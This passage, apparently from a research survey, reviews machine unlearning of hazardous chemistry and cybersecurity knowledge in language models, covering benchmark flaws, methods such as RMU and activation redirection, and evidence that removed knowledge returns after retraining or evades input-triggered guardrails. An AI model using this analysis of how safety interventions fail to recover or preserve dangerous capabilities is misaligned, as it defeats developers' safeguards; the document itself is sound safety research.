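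WMDP-Chem tests both facts about named substances and general chemical methods and principles, but doesn't label which questions test which. Synthesis, purification and analysis, the categories that depend most on shared methods, make up 118 questions, or 29%. The general knowledge category, with 31%, is the most likely to test facts about named substances, but it may also include questions about principles. The multiple-choice format probably rewards recall of names in every category, because a model can answer even a synthesis question from a memorized pairing of reagent and product. A fall in accuracy to 25%, the level expected from guessing, therefore doesn't establish that a model has lost knowledge of how the reactions work.

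Reporting scores by category would be an easy first step. It would reveal only large differences, because chance alone typically produces a gap of five or six points between groups of 127 and 118 questions.

A proper test could avoid hazardous material altogether. Researchers could choose a harmless family of compounds, such as local anaesthetics, try to remove it from a model, and ask four sets of questions:

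- facts about the anaesthetics, identified by name
- the same facts, with each compound identified only by its structure
- the reactions that produce the anaesthetics
- the same types of reaction applied to unrelated compounds

If facts about substances are localized, an intervention that targets facts about anaesthetics should make the model fail questions that name them but still answer questions about unrelated compounds. If the model can still answer when it sees only an anaesthetic's structure, it is either reaching the stored facts by another route or deriving the answers from principles. Testing it on invented compounds, which it cannot have memorized, would help distinguish these two explanations. If knowledge of reactions is entangled, no intervention should be able to remove it for anaesthetics without also removing it for all other compounds.

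Li and colleagues built simpler tests of this kind for physics, law and economics, each with a neighbouring subject that the model should keep. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* reports that removing law from Zephyr with RMU lowered the overall MMLU score by only 4.1 points, but accuracy in jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. None of the chemistry experiments reports the equivalent figure for ordinary chemistry.

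## Cybersecurity

Knowledge of a published flaw and the ability to find a new one may be stored differently in a model, just as facts about named substances and knowledge of reactions may be. Finding flaws depends heavily on programming, so some researchers expect cybersecurity to be the most diffuse of the three hazardous domains. Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* that harmful capabilities tend to come from "a diffuse and implicit combination of training signals", but they assume this rather than test it. In other experiments, it has been fairly easy to make a model fail questions about hacking.

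### Knowing a flaw and finding one

Cybersecurity facts include the port a protocol uses, the command that lists a computer's open connections, and the details of a known flaw in one version of a program. Each links a subject to an answer, just as a fact about a landmark's location links the landmark to a city, and a model might store both kinds of fact in much the same way.

Finding a new software flaw is entangled with ordinary programming, just as growing dangerous bacteria is entangled with growing yeast. Suppose a program reserves space for 64 characters and copies a user's name into it without checking the length. Someone reading the code has to notice the missing check, work out what a longer name would overwrite, and try one to see what happens. An attacker goes through the same steps as a programmer who wants to fix the bug, but then builds an exploit, an input that uses the flaw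 to take control of the program. Building the exploit draws on more specialized tricks, which might be easier to separate from ordinary programming.

A skill may also come from far more training documents than a fact does. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) estimated how much individual pretraining documents influenced two models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematical problems. For the factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they differed from question to question. For the mathematical problems, the same documents tended to influence the answers to many problems of the same type. These documents usually demonstrated a procedure, for example in a formula or code, and the models relied less on any single document than they did for the factual questions.

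If models learn to find software flaws the way they learn to solve equations, they learn from a huge number of programming documents, few of which mention security. Deleting the obviously dangerous documents would then remove many facts but leave most of the skill. This doesn't establish that the skill is spread across the model's weights, because many documents that demonstrate the same procedure could all train the same small set of weights, while unrelated facts could be stored in many different places. Ruis and colleagues studied mathematics, not hacking, and their results concern where knowledge comes from in the training data.

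*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model could rebuild a lost capability, such as one in cybersecurity or chemical synthesis, from the harmless knowledge it keeps. If so, a model might recover the capability even after perfect removal of everything in the forget set, because the forget set never contained all the knowledge the capability depends on. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

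### What WMDP-Cyber measures

Some of the questions in the cybersecurity part of WMDP have little to do with attacks. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, checked a sample of 128 questions and judged that 20 tested no dangerous knowledge. The 20 include questions about changing a file's permissions, running a job in the background, and compressing files, which anyone who administers a Linux server needs to know how to do.

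A model that has lost only the dangerous knowledge should therefore score more than 25%. Easley and Farquhar worked with Gemma 2 9B, which began at 58%. If it guesses on the 108 dangerous questions and keeps its usual accuracy on the other 20, its expected score is

(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 30%

The harmless questions are also easier than most, and the model answered all three of the examples above correctly. If it gets all 20 right, the expected score rises to about 37%. Because the sample had only 128 questions, the harmless share of the whole test could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 23%. A realistic target is still a score somewhere in the thirties, and a method that lowers the score to 25% has probably removed some harmless knowledge too.

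The three example questions also test only recall. More advanced questions may require some reasoning about code, but the model answers every question by choosing one of four options. It never has to find a flaw in a real program, write an exploit or run anything.

### Recall is easy to suppress

Easley and Farquhar's own method, LIRA, changes how a model represents a question before it begins to answer. They train a classifier to read the activations two thirds of the way through the model and estimate the probability that the question belongs to the forget set. Then they train the model's middle layers to lower that probability, while a second loss term keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original ones. They retrain the classifier to recognize the altered activations, train the middle layers against it again, and repeat the cycle.

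They compared LIRA with RMU and with gradient difference, which trains the model against the answers in the forget set and towards those in the retain set. The training text came from the WMDP collections, rewritten as questions with short written answers. These are the changes in Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | WMDP-Cyber, points | Loss on written answers to forget | Loss on written answers to keep | MMLU, points |
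|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIRA | −21.2 | +5.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| RMU | −24.0 | +1.7 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Gradient difference | −1.1 | +35.5 | +1.9 | +0.9 |

LIRA lowered the score from 58% to 37%, exactly what we would expect if the model had forgotten all the dangerous knowledge and could still answer every harmless question. It could also have forgotten some of each. The model was meant to keep its answers about general computing, the adjacent knowledge that matters most here, and its loss on those answers did not change. This is evidence that knowledge of attacks can be separated from knowledge of computers, at least when both take the form of short answers.

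The results in the table also depend on the form of the test. RMU lowered the multiple-choice score slightly more than LIRA did, but it had a much smaller effect on written answers. An increase in loss of 1.7 makes each token of the right answer about five times less probable on average, and an increase of 5.4 makes it more than 200 times less probable. Gradient difference made the right answers almost impossible for the model to write, but the model could still pick them out of a list, so the multiple-choice scores alone would suggest that the method had removed nothing.

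Easley and Farquhar note that the model may still contain the knowledge in a form it can't express, and that LIRA does not protect against someone who trains the model further.

### Steering away from a topic

A second result suggests that suppression requires no change to the weights at all. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, leave the model as it is and alter its activations whenever a question resembles the forget set. They prepare the method in three steps:

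1. A small, separate text encoder turns every document in the forget set into a vector, and an algorithm groups the vectors into clusters by topic.
2. The model reads the documents in each cluster, and the experimenters average its activations at one early layer. This gives one direction per topic.
3. They do the same for the retain set, which gives a single direction r for everything the model should keep.

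When a user asks a question, the encoder compares it with the clusters. If none is similar enough, the model answers normally. Otherwise the method averages the directions of the matching clusters into a vector p and removes the part that p shares with r:

v = p − (p·r / ‖r‖²) r

It then rescales v to the typical length of the model's activations, subtracts a fraction of it from the activation vector at each token, and restores each vector to its original length. This changes only the direction of the activations, so later layers receive vectors of normal length, whereas RMU works by making the vectors abnormally long.

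In Zephyr 7B, redirection lowered WMDP-Cyber accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5% and MMLU accuracy from 58.9% to 58.1%. RMU lowered them to 28.2% and 57.5%. The calculation used for Gemma gives Zephyr an expected WMDP-Cyber score of about 28% if it keeps its usual accuracy on the harmless questions, and more if those questions are easy. Redirection's score was slightly below that, so it probably suppressed some ordinary computing knowledge too.

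This is a large effect with little collateral damage, but most of the selectivity comes from the encoder, which is outside the model and doesn't use its activations. In a separate test on fictitious authors, Turani and colleagues applied one direction to every question regardless of topic, and the smallest model's score for general usefulness fell to zero. The direction therefore disrupts much more than the target, and the damage stays small only because the encoder controls when it is applied. Turani and colleagues state that the unwanted content stays in the parameters. Anyone who can remove the stored directions can recover the original model.

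### Features for cybersecurity, or for computers

Sparse autoencoders might offer a better view of what a method suppresses. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, built a method called Dynamic SAE Guardrails and tested it on Gemma 2 2B. It selects features whose average squared activation is much higher on the forget set than on the retain set. For each incoming text it then computes

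ρ = (tokens on which at least one selected feature is active) / (all tokens)

If ρ exceeds a threshold, the method sets every selected feature to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise, the model runs as usual. The threshold is the value of ρ that only 5% of passages in the retain set exceed. The method would thus not intervene on a news article that mentions a password once, whereas the clamping method of Farrell and colleagues would intervene at that word.

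Like Farrell and colleagues, Muhamed and colleagues tested only questions that the model answered correctly in every order of the options. In WMDP-Cyber, 275 questions (14%) met this criterion, compared with 41% in biology. Using 30 features, the guardrail lowered accuracy on these 275 questions from 100% to 26.7%. Farrell and colleagues' method lowered it to 52.7%, and RMU to 88.0%. Accuracy on a selection of MMLU questions stayed at 99.7%.

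The guardrail seems to have also blocked basic knowledge of computers, because the 26.7% score is suspiciously low. Easley and Farquhar's audit suggests that about a sixth of the questions are harmless. If so, a model that lost only dangerous knowledge should have scored around 37%, and luck would rarely produce a ten-point gap on 275 questions. The share of harmless questions is probably even higher in this group, because a small model is most likely to be consistent on easy questions.

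The MMLU questions could not have revealed this because they covered history, geography, human aging and college biology. Muhamed and colleagues included computer science when they tested the removal of biology, but replaced it with biology when they tested the removal of cybersecurity. The forget set also came from GitHub, where programmers share code, while the retain set came from Wikipedia, so features that distinguish the two could easily be features for source code, with no particular connection to security.

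Muhamed and colleagues also tried selecting features without a forget set, by searching a public catalogue of feature descriptions for "Cybersecurity" and taking the top 20 results. Going by the descriptions, about seven of these features concern digital security, such as encryption or the standard numbering of software weaknesses, and one of the seven also responds to coding more generally. Another five concern security more broadly, including national security. The remaining eight concern computing and technology in general, such as data centers, packet headers and "references to technology and tech-related topics".

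Even with this mixed collection, the guardrail outperformed both RMU and Farrell and colleagues' method on WMDP-Cyber. It worked best when it intervened on any text with a selected feature active on more than 20% of its tokens, while the best threshold for a similar collection of biology features was 60%. Automatic descriptions of features are often inaccurate, so the exact split is unreliable. Still, a method can evidently make a model fail questions about hacking by detecting that they are about computers. This would be acceptable in a chatbot that answers questions about history, but in a programming assistant it would block much of what people use the model for.

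### Attack techniques and operating systems

Lang and colleagues built a better test, UNCD-Cyber, which measures how much knowledge of general computing a model loses along with its knowledge of attacks. The questions about attacks follow ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups real attackers' techniques by purpose. About 26,000 easy questions cover one technique each. About 8,000 harder ones describe a scenario involving a known malicious program and combine two techniques on average. Another 2,000 questions cover ordinary computer science, including data structures, networks and operating systems. GPT-4o wrote all the questions, and seven doctoral students reviewed them.

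Lang and colleagues drew their forget and retain sets from published reports on cyberattacks. GPT-4o rated each report from 0 to 5 for technical detail about offensive methods. They put reports rated 5 in the forget set and those rated below 2 in the retain set, and discarded the rest. This makes the task easier than it would be in practice, because the discarded reports mix attack methods with harmless material.

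They tried eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. The table gives the accuracies of four of them, in percent:

| | Attack questions | Computer science | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 62.0 | 57.2 | 62.2 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 16.8 | 30.2 | 59.8 |
| NPO, with training on the retain set | 50.1 | 55.3 | 60.0 |
| NPO alone | 29.8 | 33.4 | 23.0 |
| RMU | 58.7 | 56.6 | 61.1 |

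Gradient ascent with retain training lowered the model's MMLU score by only 2.4 points, but its accuracy on computer science, corrected for guessing, fell from about 43% to 7%. This is the clearest sign of entanglement in any of the cybersecurity experiments, and it resembles RMU's effect on virology. Across all the models that Lang and colleagues tested, scores on attack questions and on computer science had a correlation of 0.97, partly because several methods damaged the model as a whole.

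NPO with retain training was far more selective. It removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy on attack questions but only 6% of its above-chance accuracy in computer science. Some of the attack knowledge could therefore be removed with little loss in computer science, but it is unclear whether the rest could have been. In Mistral 7B, the same method removed more attack knowledge but was much less selective, lowering the attack score from 58.9% to 27.2%, computer science from 54.2% to 39.7% and MMLU from 59.1% to 42.8%.

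Llama's accuracy of 16.8% is far below chance, so the model may still recognize many of the right answers. RMU's failure on Llama may have little to do with cybersecurity, because Lang and colleagues used settings designed for a different model, Zephyr. RMU did bring Llama 3 8B most of the way down to chance on WMDP-Cyber in Tamirisa and colleagues' experiments.

To find out which parts of the knowledge survived, Lang and colleagues borrowed a technique from educational testing. They treated each saved version of a model as a student and fitted a formula that predicts whether it will answer a given question correctly:

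ŷ = σ(f((θ − β) ⊙ q))

Here θ lists the student's mastery of each area, β lists the question's difficulty in each area, and q marks the areas the question covers with ones and the rest with zeros. ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry, so areas the question doesn't cover have no effect. The function f never decreases as mastery rises, and σ turns its output into a probability. Average mastery had a correlation of 0.93 with plain accuracy, so the extra information is in the mastery scores for separate areas.

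Unlearning removed some kinds of attack knowledge more than others. In Llama, gradient ascent with retain training did the most damage to knowledge of command and control, the ways attackers communicate with machines they have taken over, but left some knowledge of how attackers collect data from those machines. NPO with retain training hardly affected knowledge of reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target. Lang and colleagues then trained four partly unlearned versions of Llama on extra text about privilege escalation, which means gaining more permissions on a system than one should have. Knowledge of that topic fell further, and other abilities declined slightly. A model can therefore lose knowledge of some attack topics while keeping knowledge of others, and developers can to some extent target one topic at a time.

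The split between easy and hard questions is closer to a division between facts and skills than a split by topic is, but Lang and colleagues do not give separate forgetting scores for the two levels. Their estimates of average mastery were similar whether they used all the questions or only the hard ones, which suggests that unlearning affected both levels. Even the hard questions have four options and concern known programs that use catalogued techniques, so a model that retains the catalogued information can answer many of them without being able to carry out an attack.

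### Why a low score may not stop an attack

Besides answering such questions, the most capable models can now act as agents to carry out multi-step attacks in simulated computer networks.

A fall in WMDP-Cyber accuracy is weak evidence that a model has lost this kind of ability, in part because an agent doesn't need to have memorized most of what the benchmark covers. It can open a manual, search the web, or run a command and read the error message. It can also scan a machine to find which port a service uses. Losing such facts may slow an agent down, but it couldn't continue without the ability to reason about unfamiliar code, which WMDP-Cyber doesn't measure directly.

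The methods that suppress recall most efficiently may also fail to activate. Redirection and Dynamic SAE Guardrails intervene when a text resembles the forget set. An agent looking for a security flaw mostly reads source code, configuration files and logs, and long stretches of this material look the same as what a programmer reads when fixing a bug. A threshold loose enough to catch most of the agent's work would also interfere with ordinary programming. Changes in wording cause some misses even in simpler settings. When Turani and colleagues wrapped questions about fictitious authors in prompts designed to bypass safeguards, the share that triggered redirection fell from 86% to 74%.

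Unlearning might reduce agentic ability more than these arguments suggest. An attack takes many steps, and a model that starts making errors whenever the text turns to exploits might fail at one of them even if it could still reason about code. The experiments described here can't show whether this happens, because they used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, which probably had little ability to find new flaws even before unlearning.

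Existing tests therefore give little support to the claim that cybersecurity is the most diffuse domain, but researchers have not yet tested the claim where it is most plausible. That test would require a model that can already find flaws in real programs. Researchers could apply an unlearning method, then give the model programs whose flaws were discovered after its training ended, so that it could not have memorized them. The model would have to exploit the flaw in half of the programs, and find and repair it in the other half. If it became worse at exploiting flaws but repaired them as well as before, the two abilities would be separable. If it still did both well despite a WMDP-Cyber score near 30%, unlearning would have removed the facts but not the skill.

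## Removing a domain after training

When a dangerous domain is entangled with wanted knowledge, unlearning it damages that knowledge too, and asking the model the right harmless questions reveals the damage immediately. Unlearning a domain that is spread out can leave traces that stay hidden until someone retrains the model and the knowledge returns.

### Six models that differ in entanglement

Researchers had long assumed that entanglement makes unlearning do more collateral damage, but their evidence was indirect. They had compared different forget sets or algorithms on the same model, so the forget sets or algorithms could have caused the differences in damage. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) kept the forget sets and algorithms the same and varied the model.

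Wybitul and colleagues trained six models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, formed the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment represented adjacent knowledge, and all other articles formed the retain set. They trained one model normally and applied selective gradient masking to the other five for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. This form of gradient routing lets biology articles update only a few designated parameters. They used the masking only to separate biology from everything else, and didn't delete those parameters afterwards or give the unlearning methods any information about them.

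To check the separation, they averaged each passage's final-layer activations into one vector and measured the distance between the biology vectors and those for other subjects. On all three measures, the distance grew with the amount of masking, with the largest increase between the 40% and 60% models. Adjacent and retain articles also moved apart, but only about a quarter to a third as much.

They then applied RMU and two other unlearning methods to every model. Weighted gradient ascent trains the model against biology text, especially the words it predicts most confidently, while training it on retain text. Weight divergence regularization uses no biology text at all, and minimizes

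L = E_retain − λ √(meanᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²)

where E_retain is the loss on retain text, θ₀ lists the original weights and θ the current ones. It pushes all the weights away from their starting values while training on retain text repairs the damage there.

Wybitul and colleagues compared the models when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which makes the right next token about a third less probable on average. Under weighted gradient ascent and RMU, the ordinary model lost about four times as much performance on retain text as the most separated models did. Under weight divergence regularization, it lost only 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped. The effect may be smaller because this method does not direct any of its damage at biology.

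None of the methods trained on adjacent knowledge, so it was unprotected. Weighted gradient ascent again did about a quarter as much damage in the separated models. The models ranked in the same order under weight divergence regularization, though not clearly, and in no clear order under RMU. RMU did very little damage in any of the models, so its fourfold difference on retain text is between two small losses.

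This is the most direct evidence that entanglement causes collateral damage, but it comes from models about thirty times smaller than the 8-billion-parameter ones in many WMDP experiments. The experiment also separated all of biology from history and geography, which is a much coarser division than separating hazardous virology from harmless virology. It used only one model at each level of masking, so chance differences between training runs may explain some irregularities, such as the 20% model doing about as well with RMU as the most separated ones.

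Wybitul and colleagues also acknowledge that masking may change more than entanglement. It probably also changes how widely biology is spread through the model, because it steers biology into one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. Biology may therefore have been easier to unlearn from the separated models partly because it was stored in fewer places. But when other researchers planted facts about fictitious authors in a known region, unlearning there gave no better trade-off than unlearning elsewhere, which counts against this explanation.

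### Harmless questions that fail

Benchmarks can miss collateral damage. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for harmless questions that a model answers well before unlearning and badly afterwards, and that could not be answered from the forget set. To find such questions near the unlearning target, they had a language model write questions based on keywords from the forget set. For example, a harmful text about mixing two chemicals might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 10.

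The RMU model in the table had lost knowledge of hazardous biology. The other three models had learned not to answer 50 harmful requests on subjects such as drugs and weapons.

| Method | Model | MMLU, % | Average mark on adjacent questions | Share with the lowest mark afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Zephyr 7B | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7% |
| NPO, with retain training | Mistral 7B | 53.5 → 53.6 | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7% |
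| Gradient ascent, staying close to the original on retain text | Mistral 7B | 53.5 → 51.6 | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2% |
| Gradient ascent, with irrelevant answers and retain training | Mistral 7B | 53.5 → 51.2 | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5% |

Answers with the lowest mark were typically incomplete or gibberish. The RMU model, for instance, could not coherently explain how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry, although its MMLU score had fallen by only about one point.

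Ko and colleagues also trained a model by reinforcement learning to write valid questions that would make the unlearned model fail. For RMU, 74 of the 75 questions received the lowest mark. Ko and colleagues kept only questions that had already produced gibberish, so this figure does not estimate how often a user would encounter such failures. The RMU questions were close in meaning to the adjacent ones, which suggests that RMU's damage lies mostly near its target.

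If a model fails a harmless question after a domain is removed, that is weak evidence that the original model stored the answer together with hazardous knowledge. The three methods used on Mistral protected only 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so most harmless knowledge had no protection. RMU reacts to text that resembles the forget set, so a harmless question about viruses can trigger it even if the model stores the answer separately from anything hazardous.

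Ko and colleagues tried to repair one of the Mistral models by fine-tuning it on the harmless questions it had failed. Its average mark on adjacent questions rose from 3.5 to above 7, but the share of harmful answers to the original requests rose from zero to 10% or 90%, depending on the training objective. They also added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start. This kept harmful answers at zero, but new failures appeared in each of three rounds, and the average mark on adjacent questions ranged from 2.4 to 6.1.

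Repairing the model by fine-tuning it on harmless questions also brought back harmful answers. The model had apparently kept much of what it needed to write them.

### Retraining on some facts to find others

If a model regains its ability to answer questions about a removed domain after further training, it may have kept the knowledge or learned it again. Retraining on the forgotten material teaches the answers directly. The speed of recovery helps distinguish the two only if we know how quickly a model that never had the knowledge would learn it, and for most large models nobody knows this.

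Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has truly lost this fact, its weights should be the same, apart from the randomness of training, as they would have been if the right answer were 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the answer Y and the unlearned weights U(θ) is zero:

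I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can calculate this for a language model, so they estimate it with a test:

1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, and divide them at random into two groups, T and V.
2. Unlearn both groups.
3. Retrain the model on T and test it on V.

If a model retrained on the facts in T can again answer questions about the facts in V, it cannot have learned those answers from T, because T neither contains nor implies them. The answers must still have been in the weights, hidden by unlearning. Retraining on T reverses whatever had stopped the model from answering, and this carries over to V because the same unlearning run suppressed both groups of facts.

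Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, with gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They used four collections of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, groups of unrelated MMLU subjects, questions from WMDP, and the birth years of invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. Independence was hard to achieve in WMDP. A strict filter for overlapping questions left only 785 of the 3,260 in biology and cybersecurity, and they omitted chemistry. They measured

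recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method when unlearning reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. This rate is not corrected for guessing. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, or about 80% of the original knowledge after correction. Even when RMU was strong enough to push retain accuracy down to 25%, retraining restored much of the model's knowledge of historical dates.

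Two parts of the design address the objection about new learning. The original model gets the same retraining, so any improvement in answering multiple-choice questions affects both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. Deeb and Roger also took a model that had never seen the invented birthdays, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on the others. Its best score across all settings was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, so learning the facts in T helped it little or not at all with those in V. They had no such control for the real facts, which Llama had already learned. For those facts, the independence of T and V depends on how well Deeb and Roger chose and filtered the questions.

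They also checked that the test detects knowledge in a known location. They taught a model the birthdays by updating only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by updating only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to be forgotten and was 82% on those to be kept. Since the first half had not changed during unlearning, it still held the forgotten birthdays, and retraining on T brought accuracy on V back to 83%. Boglioni and colleagues likewise found that unlearning is easier to reverse when it misses the weights that hold the facts.

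The results for birthdays were different when all the layers were involved in both learning and unlearning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above chance. An early version of the experiment gave the opposite result because some names appeared twice with different birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes facts learned that way easier to remove. If so, the many unlearning experiments on invented people may make real knowledge look easier to remove than it is.

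A low recovery rate would not prove that the knowledge is gone. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on T might not expose V. The test also doesn't work for skills, because nobody can divide the ability to find software flaws into two independent halves. The filter therefore also removed WMDP questions that require a skill, such as predicting what a piece of code will return, so the high recovery rates apply to the factual parts of biology and cybersecurity.

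### Diffuse knowledge or a shallow edit

Recovery of this kind shows that the model still stores the knowledge, but not whether that knowledge is localized or diffuse. Localized knowledge that unlearning left intact would return as readily as knowledge spread across every layer.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model can retain traces of knowledge that its outputs do not reveal. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model in both languages until their outputs were almost identical. When both were then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only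 model. The faster learning therefore came from traces of Korean in the bilingual model's original weights, which training on the outputs did not pass to the third model.

The same pattern appeared when the forgotten material was multiplication and division and the model had to keep addition and subtraction. The English-only model and its arithmetic counterpart provide a baseline for relearning speed, so this design can test skills as well as facts, but it requires training a model without the unwanted material. Consistent with this, *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) reports that, in a smaller-scale control, associations a model had once learned returned faster than matched ones it had never learned, while training on a wrong answer gave no such advantage.

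Imitation from random weights can also serve as a removal method, but it is expensive. Lee, Foote and colleagues developed a cheaper version that only partly randomizes an unlearned model's weights:

θ_new = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. Training the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one then repairs it. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered text, and producing it took 60% to 80% as much compute. The method damages weights everywhere, so it doesn't need to find the knowledge first, and its success doesn't show whether that knowledge was localized or diffuse.

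Experiments on small networks show that even compact knowledge can return quickly after removal. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognize logical clauses, such as four particular inputs all being on. A person can read each clause from the weights of particular neurons. Gradient ascent made a network stop recognizing one clause but left the direction of the relevant weights almost unchanged. Further training on only other clauses revived the missing one in 46% of runs. When they instead trained a new network to imitate the old one without the target data, the same further training never revived the clause.

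Kodama and colleagues considered whether the revival came from random changes that undid a shallow edit, or from training on the other clauses, which might restore features they share with the missing one. The weights moved back almost exactly along the line of the original edit, which counts against random changes. But they did so equally when the clauses had no inputs in common, so the revival did not depend on shared inputs. In speech models, *Lost but not erased* (2026) traced the advantage in relearning a forgotten language mainly to the early layers, which shows that fast relearning can come from an identifiable part of the network.

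Most unlearning runs may stop too early. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the other half, but their internal representations of those rules lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps. A model trained further during this interval relearned most of the missing rules much faster than a new model learned them. Once the representations had faded, most of this advantage disappeared.

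The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step. A steady push in one direction moves a weight by about ηt after t steps, while random pushes move it by about η√t. The time to suppress the rules scaled with 1/η and the time to lose their representations with 1/η², as expected if a steady push caused the suppression and accumulated noise caused the loss. Relearning began to slow while the representations were still intact, because stronger suppression took longer to undo, so slow relearning does not prove removal either.

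There are signs that edits to language models are shallow too. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) found that unlearning by fine-tuning changes how a model retrieves knowledge without erasing it. This is easy to reverse, and a theoretical analysis in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests the reason is that unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions in the model's activations, which further training can restore most easily.

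A deeper edit has to reach the weights that matter to the forget set. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, score each weight's importance to the forget set as

Fᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · xⱼ(forget) / xⱼ(retain)

where xⱼ measures how active the weight's input is on each set of texts. Further training on retain text can barely change a weight whose input is inactive on that text, so an edit to such a weight should last. Across 30 unlearned models, the match between the edited weights and these scores, minus the match with equivalent scores for the retain set, had a correlation of −0.78 with how much knowledge returned. The total distance the weights had moved was a weaker predictor, at −0.36.

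Chen and colleagues then deleted the weights that mattered most to cybersecurity in Qwen2.5 14B. WMDP-Cyber accuracy fell from 58.3% to 42.9% and stayed at 41.7% after further training on retain text. RMU lowered it to 47.9%, but the same training brought it back to 55.2%. Deleting the weights also reduced MMLU accuracy from 78.8% to 66.8%, while RMU reduced it by less than a point. After correction for guessing, these scores show that deletion removed 22% of the model's general knowledge and 46% of its cybersecurity knowledge. Deleting weights is crude, and a more precise method might do less damage to general knowledge. But RMU does little damage partly because it leaves so much cybersecurity knowledge in place, so its small effect on MMLU is poor evidence that cybersecurity is easy to separate from the rest of what a model knows.

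## Filtering a domain out or training it into removable parts

Developers training a new model can leave hazardous text out of the training data, or let the model learn from that text while controlling which weights it changes. Neither approach requires them to know where an ordinary model would have stored the domain. Filtering also produces a model that never learned the domain, which most unlearning experiments lack. Training that model on the domain shows how long it takes to learn from scratch.

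### Leaving the documents out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model saw all the text. For the others, they first removed documents about the topics in WMDP-Bio, using a filter with two stages:

1. A language model extracted characteristic terms from the 24,453 papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set. A program then searched every training document for these terms and set aside any document with at least two of them.
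2. A small classifier, trained partly on papers that experts had labeled, read the documents that the search had set aside and returned those it rated as harmless.

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* announcement reports that the list had about 6,000 terms and that more than 400 million documents were screened. Screening took less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

The stronger filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two listed terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a final phase on more specialized text. The weaker filter used the classifier in the final phase, which reduced the share removed in that phase to 4.96%.

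O'Brien and colleagues discarded the WMDP-Bio questions that other models could answer from the options alone, then tested the filtered and unfiltered models on the remaining 868. The filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one, but not as low as models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method related to RMU that turns the activations on hazardous text away from their original direction. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder test, which compared the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the options side by side.

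Filtering did not appear to lower scores on the 53 MMLU subjects outside biology and medical genetics, or on tests of common sense and reading. To test adjacent knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college biology. They left out virology because it overlaps with WMDP-Bio, so their retention scores, like those of most biology experiments, don't cover the subject that filtering is most likely to affect.

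### Relearning from nothing

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on the WMDP-Bio forget set for 10,000 steps (305 million tokens). The models remained substantially resistant to this training throughout. Attackers typically need no more than several hundred steps to undo safeguards added after training.

A milder test is more informative about what the weights contain. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. General articles teach a model little about how a flu virus adapts to mammals, so the knowledge the circuit-broken models regained must already have been in their weights, as in Deeb and Roger's experiments, and the filtered models had no such knowledge to recover.

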